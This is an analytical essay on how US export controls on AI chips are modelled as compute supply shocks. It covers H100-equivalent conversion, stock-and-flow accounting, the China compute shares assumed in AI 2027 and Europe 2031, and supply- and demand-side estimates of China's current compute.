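# Export controls and chip restrictions as compute supply shocks in AI forecasts

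## Export controls and the quantities a forecast needs

An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of certain goods abroad or requires the seller to apply for a licence first. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to limit China's supply of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, stating that these chips would help modernise the Chinese military. Forecasters often account for the controls by reducing the computing power, or compute, that they assume China can obtain, then estimating the effect on Chinese AI models. The size of that reduction depends on a handful of quantities, several of which nobody can observe directly.

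### The chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply matrices and vectors, which are grids and lists of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core of what an AI model does reduces to these multiplications. Each entry in the result comes from repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. The entries do not depend on one another, so a chip can work on many of them at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many parallel cores, so it suits this work far better than the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer. In 2017 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, added special units for this arithmetic, the first of which did 64 multiply-and-add steps in a single tick of the chip's clock. The numbers also have to reach the processor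 quickly, so chips for data centres carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit right beside it.

Training a model takes an enormous amount of this arithmetic. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the process. A developer feeds data into the model, an algorithm grades the output and adjusts millions of numerical weights, and the cycle repeats. Leading developers increased the compute used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and the bureau concluded from this that whoever controls large clusters of chips can control who trains the most advanced models.

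AI companies also use compute for work other than training runs. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the computing supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that OpenAI used about 40% of its compute in 2024 on training runs, a third on serving customers, a fifth on generating synthetic training data and about 4% on research experiments. In his scenario for late 2027, the leading company uses 35% on experiments and only 20% on training runs. He calls these figures a best guess, and the later ones assume very fast progress in AI. A lab that is short of compute can protect its largest training run by serving fewer customers or running fewer experiments, so a chip shortage would not necessarily affect the size of its models first.

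Very few firms make the chips, and the important ones are outside China. Dean estimates that Nvidia chips made up about 60% of the AI compute produced in 2023, and Google's in-house chips most of the rest. Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Dean estimates that TSMC holds about 90% of its market, and South Korea's SK Hynix about 60% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, so the capacity to etch processors did not limit output. Dean expects HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, to be the limits through 2027. He projects that raw capacity for each will double every year, then adjusts for the growing difficulty of the work, which reduces growth to about 1.65 times a year. American law applies to these Asian factories through the "foreign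 direct product" rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology.

### The controls since 2022

The main steps, in order:

- On 7 October 2022 the bureau released the first set of controls, on advanced chips, on computers that contain them and on the equipment for manufacturing them.
- In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put a simpler test in place of the original definition of a controlled chip and extended the licence requirement to more countries.
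- On 15 January 2025 the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, but it announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).
- On 9 April 2025, as NVIDIA (2025) reported, the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip tailored to the Chinese market.
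- On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200.
- On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule on remote access, due to take effect three days later, which extends the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out.

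Much of this history concerns limits on the performance of a single chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the recent loosening of the rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This ratio compares individual chips, but a buyer with money can make up for weak chips, at least in part, by buying more. A forecaster needs to know a country's total compute, which requires converting different chips into a common unit.

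### The H100-equivalent

The unit comes out of the regulations themselves. In its 2023 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security grades chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts one multiply-and-add as two operations. It also multiplies by bit length, the precision of the input numbers, so that a maker can't double a chip's score merely by halving the precision. A chip reaches the rule's threshold of 4,800 with 150 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers (2 × 150 × 16) or 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers (2 × 300 × 8). The calculation uses the theoretical peak speed, summed over all the processing units on the chip. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest tier of control, as does one with a TPP as low as 1,600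 if its performance per unit of silicon area is high enough.

Nvidia's H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024, performs about 494 trillion steps a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is therefore 15,800 TPP, and dividing any other chip's TPP by that number converts it to H100e. The 4,800 TPP threshold corresponds to 0.3 H100e. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to chips below 21,000 TPP, or 1.33 H100e. On the peak speeds Dean lists, one B200, the Nvidia generation after the H100, counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the R200 he projects for 2027 counts as about six. Counting chips shipped without converting them can therefore misstate the compute supplied by a factor of several.

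The cutoff for which chips are counted also matters. Dean leaves out every chip below 4,000 TPP. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, gives an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200. If so, an H20 scores around 2,600 TPP, since the H200 has the same processing performance as the H100. A strict reading of Dean's floor would then exclude the most powerful chip that Chinese firms could legally buy before the H200 decision. The unit has other weaknesses, including that it ignores memory, but most of the estimates share it.

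### Stock, flow, shock and counterfactual

Compute stock is all the AI compute an actor owns at a given date. Flow is what it adds over a period, usually a year. Dean's world figures put the 2025 flow at 11 million H100e produced and the stock at the end of that year at 18 million. For 2026 he projects production of 25 million and a stock of 40 million. That stock is about 3 million less than the sum of 18 million and 25 million, and the difference must come from retirement or rounding.

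Dean puts growth in the world's compute stock at 2.25 times a year. At that rate, the chips an actor owns today make up only 44% of what it needs in a year's time to keep pace, so stockpiling before a ban helps only briefly. For the same reason, a control that takes effect late, when the flow of new chips is large, can remove more compute than an earlier and stricter one.

A supply shock is a change in the compute an actor can obtain that the model takes as given. For export controls, the forecaster enters a lower compute figure for China, and the model does not explain why Washington acted or predict whether the next administration will reverse the policy. Measuring the size of the shock requires a counterfactual, which is the path China's compute stock would have followed without the restriction. The shock's effect on the stock is the gap between that path and the actual one. The counterfactual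 path can only be estimated because it never happens, and much of the disagreement about what the controls have achieved is about that estimate.

### The accounting identity

The bottom-up method builds the stock from its sources:

Stock next year = stock this year − retirements + legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production + chips made abroad through intermediaries

Accessible compute = stock + rented capacity

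"Chips made abroad through intermediaries" are those that a foreign factory produces for a restricted designer because a front company placed the order. Retirements cover chips that fail or that their owners switch off as obsolete. Rented capacity is listed separately because it does not accumulate, and the renter loses the compute when the lease ends or a new rule forbids it. The law also long distinguished renting compute from acquiring chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

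An identity like this is true by definition, so all the information comes from the numbers put into it. The example below uses invented figures for one year in an imaginary country, first without an export control and then with one.

| Thousand H100e (invented) | No control | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at start of year | 100 | 100 |
| Retirements | −10 | −10 |
| Legal imports | +120 | +20 |
| Smuggled chips | 0 | +20 |
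| Domestic production | +20 | +30 |
| Chips made abroad through intermediaries | 0 | +5 |
| **Stock at end of year** | **230** | **165** |
| Rented capacity | 20 | 40 |
| **Accessible compute** | **250** | **205** |

The control removes 100,000 H100e of legal imports. Smuggling, extra domestic output and intermediaries replace 35,000, so the stock ends the year 65,000 short, or 28%. Extra renting provides access to 20,000 more, so the shortfall in accessible compute is 45,000, or 18%. A forecaster who subtracted all the banned imports would overstate the loss of accessible compute by a factor of more than two.

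With the control, the country's stock rose from 100,000 to 165,000 in a year, when it would otherwise have reached 230,000. Someone who compared only the stock before and after might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the control did nothing. If the same flows recur for a second year, the country reaches 230,000 at the end of it, exactly a year later than it would have without the control.

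The invented numbers also depend on a judgement about the counterfactual. Domestic production is 30,000 with the control and 20,000 without it, on the assumption that local factories expand because foreign chips are scarce. But they might have expanded anyway. Tang and Tran report that allowing H200 sales does not appear to be altering China's drive to make its own chips, which is some evidence that the drive does not depend much on what the US permits. If the factories would have expanded just as much without the control, the no-control column should also have 30,000, which raises its final stock to 240,000. The estimated reduction in the country's stock due to the control then rises from 65,000 to 75,000 H100e, even though the observed column is unchanged.

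A forecast that changes one line should also revise the others, because Tang and Tran expect firms to move between channels. If good chips are on legal sale, demand for rented compute may fall, since owning can be cheaper and more predictable, while a crackdown on renting could push buyers towards hardware and smuggling. An export licence also does not guarantee a shipment. Beijing has reportedly been approving imports selectively, so the legal-imports line depends on two governments as well as on the buyers. Each chip should be counted only once. A chip in a Malaysian data centre counts as rented capacity while it stays there and a Chinese firm leases it, and as smuggled once someone ships it to China illegally.

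### The fixed-share method

A much simpler way to estimate China's compute is to forecast the world's stock and assign China a percentage of it. Dean does this in his headline projection, holding China's share at around 12%. He puts the world stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 100 million at the end of 2027, so China's stock would grow from about 1 million H100e to about 12 million.

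The method is attractive because it requires only one uncertain number about China. The identity requires half a dozen, and some of those, especially smuggling, are so poorly known that adding them up may yield detail without accuracy. But under this method the controls can affect the forecast only through the percentage. Dean's reasons for keeping it steady are weak enforcement, significant smuggling and rising domestic output. These are the terms of the identity put into words, and without figures for them nobody can say how far the 12% should move when a rule changes. If the imaginary country were in a world with 2 million H100e, its share at the end of the year would be 11.5% without the control and about 8% with it, so holding the share at 11.5% would mean assuming that the control had no effect.

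For policy questions, then, the bottom-up account is the better choice, and the share can be used to check whether its total is plausible. Neither works in some models, such as a growth model with a single world economy, which cannot represent a shock to one country.

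## How scenario forecasts set China's share of compute

The 12% that Dean uses in the fixed-share method comes from his work on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive while the United States and China race to build it. The plot depends on how far China's best project trails America's, and the authors, including Dean, think compute mostly determines that gap. Dean therefore had to estimate how much compute a Chinese project could have by the end of 2027.

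### The AI 2027 forecast, step by step

Dean's estimate amounts to multiplying three numbers:

Chinese compute for advanced AI = world stock × share of it that China uses × part of that share devoted to advanced AI

The forecast starts with the world's stock of compute, which rises from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The stock grows 2.25 times a year because chip output rises 1.65-fold and chips become about 1.35 times more efficient, delivering more processing from the same area of silicon. This step does not take export controls into account.

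Dean next divides the chips among their owners. China's "Big Four" (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) own 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and 8% at the end of 2027. Dean expects export controls to make chips marginally harder for them to get, and the Chinese chips that partly make up for this to be about three years behind Nvidia's in quality. The one-point decline is the closest the forecast comes to estimating the controls' effect, and it is net of whatever domestic production adds. Though small as a share, one point of the 2027 stock is 1 million H100e, more than the roughly 770,000 the Big Four owned at the end of 2024.

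Dean then estimates compute by user instead of owner. He assigns Chinese users everything the Big Four own, plus half of what the "rest of the world" owns, a category that covers every owner outside the United States and the Big Four. Much of that category's compute is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Dean thinks Chinese companies probably use it or smuggle it home, but he offers no count to support the one-half figure. The Big Four and the rest of the world each own 9% in 2024, so China's total is 9 + 4.5 = 13.5%, which he reports as 14%. Because this total mixes owned and rented chips, it measures the compute China can access, not its stock.

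For 2027 he gives a total of around 13%, and here the arithmetic stops working. The Big Four have 8% and the rest of the world has fallen to 5%, so the same rule yields 8 + 2.5 = 10.5%. To reach 13%, China would have to use all of the rest of the world's compute. Dean does say that smuggling to other Chinese entities makes the country's total significantly higher than the Big Four's, but his categories cover every chip in the world, so those smuggled chips have to be somewhere in the same 5%. The discrepancy comes to 2.5 million H100e, about twice what he thinks China used in total at the end of 2024. (The "around 12%" in his summary is a third figure for the same quantity.)

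The last figure is the share of China's compute that goes to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of what people can do. Dean projects that this share will rise to 90% by the end of 2027, but he gives two different starting values. In his account of 2024, it is 20%, which means China uses 3% of the world's compute to develop AGI. In his projection for 2027, he says it has risen from 40%, and that China's AGI share of world compute has risen from 2%.

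| Dean's figures for China | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock (million H100e) | 8.5 | 100 |
| Share owned by the Big Four | 9% | 8% |
| Share used by China | 14% | 13% |
| Part of that use devoted to AGI | 20% or 40% | 90% |
| Resulting share of world compute | 3% or 2% | 12% |
| Resulting compute (million H100e, multiplied out) | 0.24 | 11.7 |

The 40% is probably a mistake. Twenty percent of 14% is 2.8%, which rounds to 3%, whereas 40% of 14% is 5.6%, which matches neither of his results. The mistake doesn't affect the 2027 level, which depends only on the 90%, but it does change the growth the forecast implies. China's AGI compute grows 49-fold in three years from a 20% start, and 25-fold from a 40% start.

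The projected 49-fold growth in China's AGI effort is the product of a factor of 11.8 from the world stock, 4.5 from devoting more of China's chips to AGI, and 0.93 from the change in China's share. Almost all of the growth therefore comes from factors that don't include the effect of the export controls.

### The concentration assumption

Concentration is the share of a country's compute that its leading AI project can use. In Dean's forecast, Chinese companies shift their chips to AGI development and pool them in a single national effort. Google and Meta also shift compute to AGI development, with Google's share going from about 30% to 90% and Meta's from about 30% to 80%. Only China pools its chips, while American compute stays split among rivals, the largest of which (OpenAI, for illustration) grows from 5% of world compute to 20%.

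*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up essay to its *AI 2027*, argues that AI prowess depends on how much compute a single project can command, and that chips in both the United States and China are currently scattered. Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute and doesn't use all of it for AI. OpenAI has 5–10%, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, has barely 1%. A country with far fewer chips could therefore catch up, or even take the lead, by gathering them in one place.

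The essay's numbers differ slightly from Dean's. China has 15% of world compute and puts two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, into the national project. The essay nonetheless describes this as China centralising almost all of its compute, which fits Dean's 90% much better.

Either version needs chips from outside the four big companies. Dean's Big Four own 8% of the world's compute in 2027, so even if they handed over every chip, a project using 12% would need the other 4% from elsewhere. That third of the project would run on smuggled chips, hardware owned by smaller Chinese firms, or machines in other countries. The November 2026 remote access rule is meant to restrict the use of machines abroad.

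Pooling ownership of chips also doesn't connect them into one computer. Dean doubts that OpenAI's chips in 2024, spread across at least three suppliers, were connected well enough for a training run larger than its biggest cluster allowed. A Chinese project that inherited four companies' data centres would have the same problem, and probably a worse one if it also had to combine Nvidia and Huawei hardware. It could still use scattered chips to serve models, generate training data and run experiments. So 10% or 12% of world compute is better read as the project's total compute budget than as the size of a single training run.

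### From national shares to a lag of three to six months

In the story, China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028. The AI Futures Project defends this lag in the follow-up essay, starting from the 2024 split of the world's advanced AI chips: 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. The group notes that a separate count of more than 500 AI supercomputers found a similar geographical split. It expects the split to hold through 2027, even as China keeps smuggling chips about as successfully as it does now and ramps up domestic manufacturing.

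Two cost figures support that expectation. Public reports indicated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. The essay also tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute around 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If American firms pay what Chinese firms would pay without sanctions, a quarter of the money at 1.6 times the price buys 1/6.4 of the compute. The existing split is 5 to 1, so purchases at 6.4 to 1 would slowly reduce China's share. If the rest of the world stays at 10%, China would get about 12% of new chips. The essay also predicts that Chinese cost efficiency will get worse if Washington closes loopholes and China turns to its own chips. The figures are rough enough that 15% may still be a fair guess, but they point to a falling share.

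The spending ratio has also become harder to estimate. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports estimates from a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. The team puts AI-related spending in 2026 at about $220 billion in China and $840 billion in the United States, so China still spends roughly a quarter as much. Counting only the capital expenditure of big technology firms, it spends an eighth as much. Neither ratio isolates spending on chips, and the $220 billion includes $60 billion for training and running models. Someone updating the essay could defend a US-to-China spending ratio of either four or eight. With the same 60% premium, the purchasing gap would be 6.4 to 1 or 12.8 to 1.

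Concentrating China's compute in one project makes the gap between the leading projects smaller than the gap between the countries. In the essay, the leading American company uses 15–20% of world compute in 2026 and 2027 and the Chinese project has 10%, a ratio of 1.5 or 2 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 between the countries. The essay calls this a modest compute lead. It gives no formula for converting the lead into months, but the range in the story is about what one would expect. If the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, as Dean projects, a ratio of 1.5 to 2 corresponds to a compute lag of four to seven months, and 5 to 1 to about sixteen.

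Espionage also affects the lag. In the story, the Chinese project steals algorithmic secrets and finished models, which helps it keep up but never closes the gap. The authors note that, outside the story, ideas constantly leak between companies through published papers, poached researchers and use of a rival's product. They think this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

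They also have to rule out Chinese talent making up for the missing chips. They say that in their model of AI research, multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000, with every addition as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25 times because compute becomes the bottleneck. They conclude that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make little difference.

I don't think the conclusion follows.

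If speed is proportional to a constant power of the talent pool's size, the same two figures imply that a two- to fourfold talent advantage gives a speed-up of about 1.4 to 1.9 times, which is considerable compared with a compute lead of 1.5 to 2 times. This probably overstates the effect, because part of the thousandfold increase is in quality rather than headcount. Still, the essay's conclusion depends more on its other two arguments, that secrets leak and that the United States is probably ahead on algorithms anyway.

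### Where the export control enters

Neither document has a separate parameter for enforcement, and its effect is included in China's share. The follow-up essay lists weak enforcement as the first of three assumptions it calls conservative, meaning generous to China. The other two are that China centralises while the United States barely does, and that China does so quickly, starting in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027. The essay says that relaxing any of these assumptions widens the American lead, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

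Using a single share is reasonable for a scenario. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted to describe the most likely future, so they needed the level of China's compute more than the effect of a policy on it. A single share also allows for some offsetting, since a crackdown on smuggling might push buyers towards Chinese chips and leave the total about the same. Other people can also check the share against published estimates. For instance, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' ownership at just over 5% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts smuggled and remotely accessed chips, estimates about 2.8 million H100e.

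A forecast that holds China's share of world compute constant assumes that the compute China uses grows as fast as the world's stock, which is not a cautious assumption. If China uses 13% of a world stock that grows from 40 million to 100 million H100e during 2027, it gains 7.8 million H100e that year, nearly as much as the whole world had at the end of 2024. World production in Dean's forecast rises from 11 million H100e in 2025 to 60 million in 2027. If smugglers moved the same amount of compute every year, their share of that production would fall by more than half annually. To keep their share constant, they would have to move over five times as much in 2027 as in 2025, unless Chinese chip production or compute rented abroad made up the difference. "About the same amount of success" at smuggling therefore means rapid growth in smuggling, and an enforcement agency that held the volume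 steady would be cutting China's share.

The constant share also doesn't show what China's share would have been without sanctions, but the 60% price premium allows a rough estimate. If Chinese companies would spend the same amount either way, paying 1.6 times the price gets them 62.5% of the compute they would otherwise have had, a reduction of 37.5%. If world supply is fixed and the premium applies to the whole stock, China's share would have been 24% without sanctions instead of 15%. A national project with two-thirds of that would have 16% of world compute, which is within the range the essay gives the American leader.

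On these numbers, the controls account for most or all of America's modest lead, though the essay describes them as weak. The 24% is probably too high in one respect, because part of China's stock predates the controls. It could also be too low, because companies might well have spent more if they had access to cheaper and better chips. A reader would need this quantity to judge the policy, but the essay never calculates it.

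The forecast makes strong claims about enforcement, but only in its text. It says enforcement determines whether the US has a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or a strong lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond. It predicts that mediocre enforcement would let China make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s, and that robust enforcement could delay this to the late 2030s. It estimates that decisively winning the AI race would cost a few hundred million dollars, a figure generously rounded up from another organisation's $57 million proposal for better enforcement. These claims may be right, but the 75/15/10 split can't support them because it doesn't vary with enforcement.

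### Europe 2031 and its alternative branch

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, starts from the AI Futures Project's work and changes the regional split. It measures compute by the electricity that AI data centres can draw, in gigawatts (GW). The AI Futures Project had projected 435 GW for 2030. *Compute Forecast* projects around 370 GW for 2031, with growth slowing from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by then, mainly because the world can't build enough of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

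The slower path came from a revision that the AI Futures Project had not yet published. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast gives the revision's main figures as 300 GW by 2030, with the United States at 87% and China at 11% in 2026, and at 84% and 16% by the end of the decade. So the group had replaced China's constant share with a rising one. The new split leaves about 2% for the rest of the world in 2026 and nothing by the end of the decade.

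Europe 2031 rejects that last part. It counts existing and announced data centres and concludes that Europe's share is about 5% now, will briefly reach 8% in 2028 and will be back just above 5% in 2031, with another 11% going to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India. It takes China's share almost unchanged from the other forecast, at 15%, so the two forecasts are not separate evidence about China.

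| Forecast | Unit | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2024 to 2027 | AI chips | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI Futures Project's revision, end of decade | GW | 84% | 16% | about 0% |
| Europe 2031, default, 2031 | GW | just under 70% | 15% | 16% |
| Europe 2031, alternative, 2031 | GW | about 60% | 13.5% | about 26% |

The China column switches from processing power to gigawatts partway down. Chinese chips do less work per watt, so measuring China's compute in gigawatts overstates its share of processing power. Europe 2031 notes in a footnote that China's current share is 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, which implies that a gigawatt of Chinese capacity does around 40% as much processing as a gigawatt elsewhere. If that ratio held, 15% of the world's gigawatts in 2031 would be under 7% of its H100e. That is about half the share Dean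 gave China for 2027, though the comparison isn't exact because Dean's figure includes rented chips. The change of unit therefore makes expectations for China seem to hold steady or rise across the forecasts, when in processing power they fell substantially. Europe 2031 uses gigawatts because policymakers have to plan for power supply, and because its main comparison is between Europe and the United States, which use the same hardware, so the unit doesn't distort the result.

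The scenario's alternative branch, told as an epilogue, is the closest these forecasts come to a quantified supply shock. Europe adopts a much more ambitious compute policy and reaches 15% of world compute by 2031. The authors assume that chip factories are already running close to capacity, so Europe's extra chips have to come from other buyers. The United States loses about nine percentage points, China loses about 1.5, and the remaining countries' share falls slightly. Export controls do not change in this branch, and China's loss comes only from American chips going to European buyers instead.

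They explain China's small loss by saying that the country is actively decoupling its compute from the West. If every region gave up chips in proportion to its default share, a ten-point gain for Europe would cost China about 1.6 points. The assumed loss is 1.5 points, so decoupling barely reduces it. If China had really stopped depending on American chips, it should lose much less than its proportional share, so either the decoupling is further off than they suggest or the 1.5 is too high.

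### What has changed since 2025

According to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted in September 2026 that the United States would have 80% of global computing power by 2028 and China 15%. He also said that the American share was 50% in 2025, far below the 75% that the AI Futures Project estimated for 2024. He gave no method or unit in the reported remarks, so the 15% adds little to the estimates above.

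Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American compute advantage over China at 9 to 1. If the follow-up essay's concentration figures stayed the same, the leading American project would have about 2.7 to 3.6 times the compute of a Chinese national project, up from 1.5 to 2 times. Parrack responds to the objection that China could pool its compute while the United States can't, whereas *AI 2027* has China already pooling its compute by 2026.

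By the spring, compute in the United States was also not yet fully concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that frontier developers still used less than half of the world's roughly 20 million H100e in May, although OpenAI and Anthropic could expand their shares rapidly over the next few years. This is consistent with the 15–20% projected for a single leader, but it leaves plenty of compute for either country's top project to absorb, so concentration is at least as uncertain as the national shares.

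The dates have also moved. *AI 2027* was updated in November 2025 with a note that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence, which it has arriving in 2030 if governments don't act. It is a proposal, not a forecast of how the existing controls will play out, but its date matters for the earlier argument about chips because *Why America Wins* expected the American lead to shrink to nearly zero by 2030 if enforcement stayed as weak as it was in 2025.

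## Estimates of the compute China already has

Any forecast of a supply shock starts from the compute China has today. If that estimate is 30% too high and the growth rates stay the same, the forecast for every later year will be 30% too high as well. The most detailed public estimates come from two articles that the newsletter ChinaTalk published on consecutive days in April 2026. One estimated the stock from chip supply and the other from chip demand, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

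### Adding up the channels

In his supply-side article, Aqib Zakaria adds up the chips China has bought legally, smuggled in or made at home, plus those it can access by renting abroad. His total therefore measures accessible compute rather than China's own stock. He does not subtract chips that have burned out.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
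| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **about 2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

Zakaria considers the estimate of legal purchases the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show roughly what they sold to China. Nearly all of these chips are Nvidia's, and most are models it designed to comply with the export limits at the time.

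Two Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B and 910C, account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from domestic production. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head has sold about 470,000 units, but they add only 70,500 H100e because each is much less powerful than an H100. These figures rely on the makers' rated speeds, and Zakaria calls it an open question how good Huawei's chips and software are. If Huawei's chips ran at half their rated speed, the total would fall by about 350,000 H100e, more than the difference between the low and high ends of the range for legal purchases.

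Rented capacity is the largest channel and the one he knows least about. He used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input from a range of possible values many thousands of times to produce a spread of results. The inputs include data centres in Southeast Asia that serve ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and a multiplier, necessarily a guess, to account for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November, has since lowered the estimated rented share of China's compute from more than a third to about a fifth.

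The published range for the total, 1.75 to 4.8 million, looks wider than the ranges for the four channels justify. Its limits are the sum of the four lower ends and the sum of the four upper ends, which would be correct if every channel were at its low end together or its high end together. But an error in the count of smuggled chips has little to do with an error in the estimate of Huawei's output. If the four errors were independent, a rough calculation gives a 90% range of about 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range may still be a sensible allowance for mistakes in the method, but a forecaster who uses it in a model as a true 90% range will overstate how much of the uncertainty comes from the baseline.

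### Working backwards from demand

In a demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino calculates how many chips China would need for the AI work it evidently does. He starts with inference, which means running finished models for users. Adding up chatbots, business customers, recommendation feeds, video generation, surveillance and other uses, he gets the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock.

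He estimates that about 300 million casual users, who each send a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100e in total. He estimates that business customers need around 50,000, assuming that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. He attributes another 45,000 to government surveillance, military and industrial systems, and says he trusts this number least.

Chips that serve users are often idle, for example at night. Corvino assumes they are busy 55% of the time, so 237,000 H100e of continuous work requires about 431,000 H100e of chips.

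Training needs a different calculation because it comes in bursts. Corvino starts with DeepSeek's V3 model, which the company said took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H800. He raises this figure by half because he thinks Chinese labs have reasons to understate their compute, then estimates how many runs and experiments all the country's labs carry out. He gets 298 million H100e-hours a year, equivalent to about 70 of the adjusted V3 runs. If a training chip works for four months of the year at 80% utilisation, it supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

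Inference and training together come to about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino treats as the fewest chips that could do the work. To get from there to everything China has, he assumes that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use at a given moment, since many chips are in transit, waiting for installation or idle between training runs:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The estimate is 5.6 million if 10% is in use and 1.9 million if 30% is. Corvino acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on this percentage, which he bases on conversations and on the range others commonly propose.

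The division by 20% also allows for idle chips twice. He defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 he divides by it already includes an allowance for idle chips. By his own figures, the compute running at a typical moment is 237,000 H100e for inference and, if the training hours are spread over the whole year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing that sum by 20% gives 1.4 million. The work he counts would imply 2.8 million only if slightly under 10% of the fleet were running, which is just below the bottom of his range.

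The 20% is unlikely to be the share of chips that are in service at all, though that reading would make the number defensible. It would mean that four-fifths of China's chips are in boxes, unfinished data centres or reserve, even though Chinese companies are paying to rent and smuggle more.

Corvino and Zakaria did not exchange numbers until both had finished, so neither copied the other, but the match still deserves very little weight. Corvino's method could have agreed with any supply figure between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The two totals also measure slightly different things, because Corvino's last step scales up to the chips China has purchased, while Zakaria's 2.8 million includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies only rent. Without the rented capacity, the supply count is 1.8 million. The demand-side estimate is useful for its lower bound of 558,000, and all the estimates that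 follow are well above it.

### How the unit changes the picture

The H20 shows what happens when chips become H100e. Zakaria estimates that China legally bought 1,495,352 of them before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. An H20 has about 15% of the peak processing speed of an H100, so the conversion is:

1,495,352 × 0.1496 ≈ 224,000 H100e

China also bought about 116,000 H800s, each counted as one H100e. It bought thirteen times as many H20s, but they add only about twice as much compute to the total.

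Peak speed is a fair guide to a chip's training performance, because training keeps the arithmetic units busy. Inference is often limited by memory speed instead. To produce each new piece of text, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the stored conversation from memory, and it does relatively little arithmetic on them. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually high memory bandwidth for its processing speed, and ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than the H100 at serving models.

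Prices also suggest that Chinese buyers valued the H20 for more than its arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China spent almost $18 billion on H20s totalling about 220,000 H100e, or roughly $82,000 per H100e. The same report gives a manufacturer's price of about $18,000 per H100e for the servers at the centre of a large smuggling case. Scarcity explains some of the difference, since Chinese buyers had few legal alternatives, but probably not all of it.

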